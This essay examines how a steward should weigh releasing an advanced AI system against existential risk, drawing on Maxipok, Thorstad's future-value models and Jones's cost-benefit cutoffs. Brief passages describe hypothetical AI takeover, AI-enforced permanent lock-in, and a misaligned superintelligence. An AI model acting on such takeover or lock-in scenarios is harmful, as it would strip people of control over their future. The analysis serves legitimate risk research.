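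## Is survival the only thing that matters about the long future?

Whether a steward should release an AI system can depend on whether the value of the future (V) is 50 or 1,000 times the value of having the benefits five years early (G). People who give safety an enormous weight usually assume that V is far more than 1,000 times G, and that humanity will get nearly all of it if it avoids an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that avoiding catastrophe is far from enough to secure that value. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the present is very dangerous should expect the future to be worth much less than they usually claim. In a family trust, the first dispute would be about the condition of the capital when the grandchildren receive it, and the second about how much capital there is.

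### A world government that prevents extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. Existing governments could cut the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten its control over citizens, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

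If a future without the world government is worth 1 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is 0.99. With the world government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 0.95, so governments should refuse to form it. Forming it has an existential impact of +0.01, from the extra chance of survival, and a trajectory impact of −0.05, from the change in how good a surviving future is. Maxipok implies that governments should form it anyway, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts under that principle. Absolute priority for safety implies the same. A steward could face a similar choice if the safest way to develop AI were to give one company or one state exclusive control of it.

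### Near-worthless or near-best

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this never arose. They would be ruled out by an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and nothing people do can put the future anywhere else. Differences within a cluster would then be tiny compared with the gap between the clusters, so almost all the good anyone could do for the long future would come from making the lower cluster less likely. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of this assumption.

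Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might converge on the best possible one over time. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. Growing wealth might help, because once people run out of things they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of a very rich society's resources. But a permanent dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Rich people might spend their surplus on living for ever or on being richer than everyone else. Others might sincerely want to do good but fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. Although these possibilities don't show that convergence is unlikely, they make it hard to be nearly certain of it, which is what Dichotomy requires.

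Another defence is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion people lived at any one time on a restored Earth, all of them happy, free and at peace, hardly anyone would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If a society like that is already close to the ceiling, most futures in which humanity does well might be close to it too. But this defence works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to reach and high enough that the present world is far below it.

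The badness of suffering also seems to have no limit, since ten times as many people in lifelong agony seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems. If the value of happiness has a low limit and the badness of suffering has none, even a minuscule chance of filling those systems with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation. This is a problem for anyone who defends putting survival first by claiming that the value of happiness has a low limit.

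The last defence is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future devoted to it would be enormously good and other futures near-worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But twice is far less than a thousand times, and perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical quantities behind them. In informal polls, people also tended to refuse a fifty-fifty gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence.

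They think Dichotomy would fail anyway, because different groups may control different parts of the future. If a group that made the best use of its resources held 30% of settled space and everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would have about 30% of its possible value. Anyone who could shift those shares slightly could change the total. This argument is strongest when a few groups hold most of the power. With millions of independent groups, their differences would largely average out, and the total would be hard to influence.

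Uncertainty about Dichotomy also counts against acting on it. Someone who gives it a 50% chance, and otherwise thinks that every level of value is equally likely, should still think there is a good chance that the future's value will fall somewhere in between. A defender could answer that Dichotomy should carry more weight because more is at stake if it is true. But the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories about how good the best futures could be, and a steward who followed it would soon be basing decisions on theories that are almost certainly false.

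### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok might also be right if the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. The Roman Empire lasted for centuries, but a million years from now it may make no difference to how well anyone lives. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. If an AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that civilisation would count, so a steward following the rule would have no particular reason to prevent an AI takeover.

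They also think advanced AI could make political arrangements last far longer than any empire. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version. The distances between stars might make settled systems easy to defend, which would make the first division of space permanent. A dictator who held power for even ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AI developed in the meantime to rule indefinitely. They consider this kind of lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century.

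That estimate is a personal judgment, and backups don't protect a regime from rivals or from a constitution that its enforcer comes to interpret differently. But the case against the world government depends on its harm being permanent. If the 5% loss had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting and would otherwise fade quickly, forming the government would have an expected value of 0.995, better than 0.99. Anything that makes a bad arrangement easier to undo therefore makes it less dangerous to try. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* recommends clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties, and suggests postponing some irreversible decisions.

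### When a lock-in counts as a catastrophe

In an online discussion of the paper, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, and that critics should ask how often it is good guidance compared with other rules. He proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most arrangements that people could lock in, and that would predictably lead away from the best futures, would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available. Those arrangements would then be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok. He accepted that there are exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

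This is a good reply when the lock-in is terrible. A rule against catastrophe also has a practical advantage, since rival governments may agree not to end the world even if they could never agree on which values should shape it. But the rule doesn't help with the world government, which keeps 95% of the future's value, and someone still has to decide how large a loss counts as a catastrophe.

That decision can reverse the ranking of a steward's options. Suppose the steward can release a system now, give it to one government, or spend five years on safety work under the shared oversight of several countries. Giving it to one government would be the best way to prevent extinction, but if humanity survived, there would be a 10% chance that that government took permanent control and wasted 30% of the future's value. This example ignores the benefits of early release.

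| Option | Chance of extinction | Chance of catastrophe if a 30% loss counts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2% | 2% | 0.980 |
| One government | 0.5% | about 10.5% | 0.965 |
| Shared oversight | 1% | 1% | 0.990 |

Handing the system to one government is the safest option if a 30% loss doesn't count as a catastrophe, and by far the most dangerous if it does. The expected values are the same either way, because they depend on how much is lost, not on whether the loss is called a catastrophe. A steward could draw the line at a 10% loss or a 90% loss, but would need a reason for the choice. The natural reason is how bad the loss would be compared with the extinction risk that accepting it would remove, and a clear line was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

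### How much future is there to lose?

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century is worth v if humanity survives it, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If W is the expected value of the whole future, then

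W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but can't affect later risks. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for the century and then faces the same prospects as before, worth W. Together these are worth v + W, which simplifies to v/r. The cut adds fr to the chance of getting them, so the gain is

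fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even removing it completely is worth only one century. The value of a proportional cut doesn't depend on the starting risk, because a higher risk leaves more percentage points to remove but also shortens the future that each point protects. Removing a single percentage point is therefore worth less when the risk is higher, about a twentieth of a century at 20% and half a century at 2%.

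Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity will face a 20% existential risk every century after the AI system is released, the future is worth 400 years, so a one-point reduction is worth a delay of only four years. If early release would double the value of life for five years, G is worth five years and V is 80 times G. This is below the original example's threshold for waiting, 98 times G, so the steward should release. If early release would improve those five years by only a tenth, V is 800 times G and the steward should still wait. A much smaller future therefore weakens the case for waiting, but early release is still justified only if its benefits are very large.

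Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that some of the largest estimates of the value of reducing existential risk come from confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which would mean 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every one of ten million centuries, and people alive today have very little control over the risk across that whole span.

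They would be relying on their successors. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million. If later generations will take large risks, protecting the future now achieves less than it appears to.

Removing one danger is also less valuable when others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved would cost between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad allowed for a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

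The future might also be small because few people are born. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, three or four times the number alive today. Nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years, and digital minds, if they come to exist and count morally, might multiply much faster than people. But the projection is a useful check on estimates that assume a planet will hold as many people as it can support.

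But later centuries may be worth more than this one. If this century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 5v when it is 2%. If the values instead grow as squares (v, 4v, 9v and so on), the same cut is worth 4.5v at 20% risk and 495v at 2%. Growth therefore makes safety more valuable in every case, but especially for people who think the risk is low.

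Improving the future can compete with protecting it even on Thorstad's most pessimistic assumptions. With a constant 20% risk and no growth, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, while making every later century 5% better is worth 0.2v, though it may be much harder.

### If the danger is temporary

Defenders of a vast future usually reply that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity was passing through a "time of perils", having gained the power to destroy itself but not the wisdom to avoid doing so. A person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life after that if they survive, has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

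The table shows the value that *High risk, low reward* calculates for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when it starts at 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

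The reply works if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts both. New technology has made the present dangerous, and later technology will be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does. That is far short of the thousandfold drop in risk that a vast future requires. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

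Thorstad is also unconvinced by the argument that richer societies will spend enough to make themselves safe. Each country would prefer others to pay, and some safety technology is itself dangerous. For example, equipment that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that the stakes can be high even if the period of danger probably isn't temporary. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will always be 20%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7v, seventeen times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. To show that little is at stake, a critic would have to show that a vast future is extremely unlikely.

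In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad replied that nobody had given good reasons for the 1%. The risk would have to be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. He compared this with the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, which he said nobody should give a 1% chance despite the enormous stakes. Yetter-Chappell responded in the comments that the two ideas are nowhere near equally credible, and that the original paper had only called the arguments for a temporary danger "inconclusive".

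Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and calling an argument inconclusive doesn't justify ignoring its conclusion. But a figure like 1% still needs evidence, especially when almost all of the expected value depends on it. A reader of Yetter-Chappell's essay suggested that a slower decline in risk, which would be easier to believe, would be enough for an enormous future. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 10% five centuries later and about 1% after 95 centuries, and keeps falling in the same pattern. Over ten million centuries, the future is then worth about 58v, compared with 4v at a constant 20% risk. The total becomes enormous only if value also grows. If each century is worth v more than the last, the future is worth about 40 million v, compared with 20v with the same growth and a constant 20% risk.

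### Who controls the remainder

AI is missing from this dispute. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, limited his doubts to arguments that do not appeal to it. *High risk, low reward* mentions in a footnote that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but sets this possibility aside as too complicated for one paper. A steward has to consider it, because if safe AI would make later centuries safe, V could be vast after all. But putting a single entity in charge of civilisation is also the kind of lock-in that worries MacAskill and Assadi.

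How long the danger lasts also affects their world-government case. They suppose that the government removes a risk this century but does harm for ever. But a government that lasted for ever would presumably go on stopping terrorists. If the 1% risk would otherwise recur every century, the future without the government is worth 99v. A government that only halved the risk would raise this to 199v, or 189v after the 5% loss, and would be well worth having. Their verdict holds if the danger would have ended soon anyway.

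The steward choosing between one government and shared oversight has the same problem. Suppose either arrangement would cut later risk to 0.1% a century. Shared oversight is then worth about 989v and the single government about 964v, because the single government might take permanent control. But if the countries sharing oversight kept competing and later risk stayed at 1% a century, shared oversight would be worth only about 98v. The steward would then have a strong reason to accept the single government, even with a one-in-ten chance of permanent misrule.

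Neither sum includes the patients waiting for new medicine. Even a steward who cared only about future generations would have to weigh a lower chance of extinction against a worse future or a less accountable ruler. Saving all the capital in a trust does not protect the grandchildren if a stranger then controls it permanently.

The steward might try to limit the danger by giving the single government control for only ten years unless other countries renewed its mandate. A court can remove a trustee who refuses to step down, but a time limit on control of advanced AI would work only if someone outside that government still had the power to enforce it.

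## How much risk would a cost-benefit calculation accept?

A steward who weighs an AI system's benefits against the future it endangers needs some idea of what each is worth. Economists can estimate the value of a life from the risks people take for money. If 10,000 workers each accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for an extra $1,000, together they receive $10 million, and on average one dies. American agencies use about $10 million per life when deciding which safety rules are worth their cost.

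The Stanford economist Charles Jones used this figure to work out when society should run a powerful AI and when it should stop. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, spread the $10 million over the forty years that a typical forty-year-old American has left. A year of life is then worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. (The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.)

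### What extra money is worth

An extra $1,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a banker. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly extra money loses value as a person consumes more. Suppose the banker consumes twice as much as the cleaner. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to the banker as to the cleaner if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

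At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. At γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling. On a scale where death scores 0 and a year of average American life scores 6, Jones's formula for γ = 2 is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Someone who consumes twice the average scores 6.5, someone who consumes ten times the average scores 6.9, and infinite wealth would bring the score to 7. An average American who gambles everything on infinite wealth could therefore lose 6 points and could gain only 1.

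Most estimates cited in *The Economics of p(doom)* put γ above 1. But they come from people's choices about their own money, and nobody has measured how γ applies to the survival of humanity.

### Forty years or four and a half

In Jones's simpler model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides in advance how many years to run it. All the growth and all the risk then arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep their new standard of living forever.

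One more year of AI raises consumption by 10%, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. That risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from another year of AI would then equal the gain.

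| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should not stop until they are 55 times richer, and by then they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of AI brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%. Society should then never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones invented both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk to within a percentage point. So at γ = 1, the best choice under the model could be to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or to never switch the AI on, and we don't have the evidence to tell which.

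People with different incomes would also choose differently. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption and would accept the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their own consumption and would refuse the AI even at 1%. A steward acting for both would face a conflict between present beneficiaries even before considering the unborn.

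Jones assumes that the poorer person shares in the growth, and that person's willingness to gamble depends on it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that could lose their work to AI and can't buy shares in the companies that would profit. These households may veto AI development even if the winners gain enough to compensate them, because nothing obliges the winners to pay. If the households could buy those shares, they could insure themselves against displacement.

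### One gamble at the start

Jones's second model is closer to the steward's decision. The steward either launches the AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or never launches it. The risk cutoff is the highest risk at which launching still has the higher expected value. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

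This model discounts later years at an effective rate equal to impatience plus mortality minus births, and Jones sets this rate at 2% a year. One point of well-being every year forever is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 points today. At γ = 2, life at the ceiling is worth 7 points a year, or 7 × 50 = 350 points today.

Without AI, people start one point below the ceiling, and economic growth shrinks the gap by 2% a year. This gap lowers the total value of their future by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 points, to 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the loss is only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 points, and the future is worth 341.7. The steward should launch if 341.7 times the chance of survival is more than 325, so the cutoff for acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

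If the AI also halves mortality, people live for 200 years on average and the effective discount rate falls to 1.5%. The future with AI is then worth 458 points, and the cutoff rises to 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
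| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, halving mortality raises the cutoff far more than making everyone infinitely rich. Extra consumption runs into the ceiling, but extra years of life do not. A cure that prevents a death and a catastrophe that causes one both change how many years people live, so Jones describes them as being "in the same units". In the simpler model, only the sum of the two death rates matters. An AI that adds 1% a year to the risk of extinction and takes half a point off ordinary mortality is, for this purpose, an AI with a yearly risk of 0.5%. (The same comparison underlies an argument for launching early for the sake of people already alive.)

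Any other danger that AI removes has the same effect. Jones assumes that there is no risk of extinction without AI, an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise in many models of this kind. If other dangers posed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and a safe AI ended them all, the 4.9% cutoff would nearly double, to 9.6%.

### From 7% towards zero

The 7.1% cutoff for unlimited consumption comes from a short calculation. Let r be the effective discount rate and g the growth rate without AI. At γ = 2, a future of unlimited consumption is worth 7/r, and a future without AI is worth 7/r − 1/(r + g). Let d be the cutoff, the risk at which the two options are equally good:

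(1 − d) × 7/r = 7/r − 1/(r + g), so d = 1/7 × r/(r + g).

The 1/7 is how far today's life falls short of the ceiling. The other fraction reflects the weight the steward gives to the years before ordinary growth closes the gap. When r and g are both 2%, that fraction is 1/2, so the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%.

The cutoff approaches zero as r does. It is about 0.7% when r is 0.1% and about 0.07% when r is 0.01%. Jones observes that when an infinite and effectively undiscounted future is at stake, even unlimited wealth is not worth any one-time risk of extinction.

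This is because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. With no discounting, reaching it at once adds a total of 1/g, or 50 points, which is about seven years of life at the ceiling. If humanity's future would otherwise last a million years, a steward should therefore accept a risk of at most seven in a million to make everyone infinitely rich today. Bostrom's comparison between a short delay and a very long future works the same way.

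A steward who only weighs costs and benefits can end up almost as cautious as one who gives safety absolute priority. But if the future is infinite and r is exactly zero, the steward can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 1% risk, just as when catastrophe counts as infinitely bad.

The result also holds only if well-being has a ceiling. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so the gap in well-being between an economy growing at 30% and one growing at 2% widens for ever, and a more patient steward has more reason to gamble. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the cutoff at γ = 1 from 45% to 88%. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%.

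### From 3% to 91%

Jones found that even someone who gives future generations nearly full weight could accept a large risk if AI lengthens lives. He lowered the effective discount rate to 0.55% without AI. If AI brings unlimited consumption and does not affect mortality, the cutoff is 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. If AI also halves mortality, the effective rate with AI drops to 0.05%, and the cutoff rises to 91% in both cases.

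One point of well-being a year forever is worth about 182 points at a discount rate of 0.55% and 2,000 at 0.05%. The future with AI is therefore worth about eleven times the future without it, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is about as good as never trying.

Most of that elevenfold gain comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster for ever. The model counts every extra person's well-being in full. Someone who does not think creating extra happy people makes the world better has no reason to accept a 91% risk.

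Jones tested this assumption with an example in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population once, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the original assumption, a constant birth rate, is not important. It does raise the maximum accepted risk from 50% to 91%, but 50% is still an enormous risk.

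The cutoff is so high because Jones assumes that, without AI, mortality stays at 1% forever. He does let consumption grow by 2% a year without AI, which reduces the benefit of unlimited wealth to seven years of life. If ordinary medicine would instead double lifespans in 500 years, then in the version with a fixed number of births, AI would provide the doubled value 500 years earlier. This is equivalent to gaining 250 years at the higher level, which justifies a risk of about 0.025% in a future of a million years. A steward who expects medicine to keep improving can therefore value future generations highly and still insist on very low risk.

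### Now or in five years

Jones compares launching now with never launching, but the steward can also wait. In Jones's second model at γ = 2, with 10% growth and no change in mortality, launching now at a 2% risk is worth 334.8 points. Five years of ordinary life followed by a launch at a 1% risk is worth 335.5, so waiting is slightly better. If the AI also halves mortality, launching now is worth 448.8 points and waiting is worth 439.8, so the steward should launch now.

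This result again depends on the constant birth rate, which implies that five more years of ordinary mortality would leave every later generation about 2.5% smaller. Even with very little discounting, the steward therefore should not wait five years for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. With a fixed number of births and a million-year future, waiting would lose only about two and a half years' worth of value, so any reduction in risk of more than about 2.5 in a million would justify it.

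Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, extended Jones's simpler model to allow 2% growth while the AI is off. This shortens the time society should run the AI, in one case from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considered a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its level, so that a 10% cut would lower a 1% risk to 0.9%. In most cases the pause did more harm than good because it postponed very fast growth. It helped only when the value of extra consumption fell slowly as consumption rose, and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. Houlden's results on the ideal length of a pause were affected by a coding error, and with the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some cases.

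The hardest part to estimate is how much a delay reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building stronger models. The model starts from a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that developing AI at full speed, over 18 months, would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company can spend all its computing power on safety first and then develop the stronger models on the original schedule. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, seven and a half months of it is enough to keep the monthly risk under a set ceiling, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would receive over five years. If it is much less productive, customers lose 13% of that value to a longer delay, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains.

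Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and does not assign a value to a catastrophe. This avoids the disputes about γ and discounting, but a steward would still have to decide whether removing most of a 75% risk is worth losing 13% of five years' services. Few people would hesitate to accept that trade, but the decision would be harder if the starting risk were 2%.

### Where the scale starts

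*The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, gives much lower cutoffs than Jones. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, its planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% at γ = 1.5, and only about one in 87,000 at γ = 2. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) The planner accepts somewhat more risk if the danger is delayed. At γ = 1.5, it accepts a 1.2% chance of extinction fifty years after launch, or certain extinction if that is at least 196 years away.

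At γ = 2, most of the disagreement with Jones comes from the level of consumption at which life is assigned zero value. In Jones's formula that level is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. A large part of humanity lives on less, and those people plainly do not think they would be better off dead. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets the level at a subsistence minimum, but its cutoffs imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American the minimum would be less than a dollar a year, which nobody could survive on. At such a high multiple, the value assigned to life is already almost at its ceiling, so AI can add practically nothing to it.

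Setting the zero at $2 a day would lower Jones's cutoff from 7.1% to about 0.9%. But the formula would value a year of an average American's life at more than fifty times their yearly consumption, when their choices suggest about six times. No version of the curve at γ = 2 fits both the risks Americans take and the value poor people place on their lives. The cutoffs are best used to see whether each assumption raises or lowers the acceptable risk, and a steward should not treat 4.9% as a safety standard.

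The scale also doesn't measure how much control people have. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), an objective made up only of consumption, total well-being or survival leaves much of what makes a good life unspecified. On Jones's scale, people whom an AI kept rich and healthy for 200 years without letting them decide anything would score almost 7. A steward who regards permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would have to subtract something for it, but couldn't work out how much from either set of cutoffs.

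*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) instead criticizes Jones's models for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. If it had reasons to treat people well, extinction would be less likely. The risk of a particular launch might then fall below the cutoff, but the cutoff itself would not change.

### What safety is worth paying for

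If somebody is going to build the AI anyway, the remaining decision is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's national income, through reduced economic activity, when it faced a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

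If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American income of about $85,000 per head a year. But it is a single payment to protect all of a person's remaining years, and spread over two decades it comes to about $5,000 a year.

The right amount also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

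Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1%, or about $850 per American a year, in 65% of the simulations. In 33%, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little. In the central case, no spending is worthwhile if the assumed risk is lowered to 0.1%. The 65% and 33% figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Nobody has measured how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

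These figures give no weight to future generations. In most of the simulations, people alive today should pay for safety out of self-interest alone. If Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, the average share rises to 18.4%, and spending at least 1% is justified in 84% of the simulations.

### A tenth of humanity or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

One of the main objections to these models, which Jones raises himself, is that they treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs.

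If 800 million of today's eight billion people died, the population would return to eight billion in less than eleven years at 1% annual growth, whereas extinction allows no recovery.

Jones's second model includes future generations and still treats losing a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. With a constant birth rate, the loss makes every later generation a tenth smaller, so the expected number of people at any future date is the same in both cases. If the survivors had more children and restored the old numbers, later generations would lose very little, and the 10% chance of extinction would be far worse.

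*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how the amount of risk a person would accept depends on whom they care about. An entirely selfish person considers dying alone and dying with everyone else equally bad, and equally good reasons to enjoy things now. If someone cares about their descendants as much as themselves, births in a stable population make up for ordinary deaths, and only extinction threatens the family's future.

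Growiec and Prettner also find that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they value anything whose benefits come later, even work to prevent extinction. In Jones's formula, an unavoidable extra extinction risk of 1% a year would raise the effective discount rate from 2% to 3%, and the cutoff for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 8.6%. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will work, since those also make the future more worth protecting.

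By Jones's reckoning, a steward who may take a 29% risk of extinction to double lifespans may also kill 2.3 billion people to give everyone else the same benefits. Hardly anyone would allow that, so the high cutoffs are hard to defend if one accepts that the two cases are equivalent. A defender could answer that the gamble is fairer because everyone alive faces the same danger and could gain the same benefits. But the gamble could also prevent future people from being born, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can lose anything by never existing.

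## What follows if only people now alive count?

Georgina Nestle could complain about her grandfather's trust because she was eventually born. If an AI system ends humanity, the steward will have destroyed everything future generations stood to receive, but no remainder beneficiary will ever exist to go without it or to complain. Some philosophers conclude that the unborn lose nothing by extinction. If they are right, V should cover only the lives of people already alive, and the case for waiting may fail.

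### When a gift to the unborn fails

Trust law protects the unborn for as long as they may still be born. Suppose a man leaves money to his wife for life and then to his grandchildren, but has no grandchildren when he dies. The trustee must still look after the capital for any grandchildren born later. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, an English court may approve new terms on behalf of people not yet born, but only if the change benefits them. When judges tested whether a gift might take effect too late, they used to assume that a woman of eighty could still have a child. In 1964 Parliament introduced a presumption that women over 55 cannot.

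Once no grandchild can be born, the gift fails and the property passes to the next in line. That may be another branch of the family, as with half of the Nestle fund. If the will names nobody else, the money goes back to the dead man's estate, or to the Crown if he has no relatives. Whoever takes the money owes nothing to the grandchildren who were never born, and nobody sues on their behalf.

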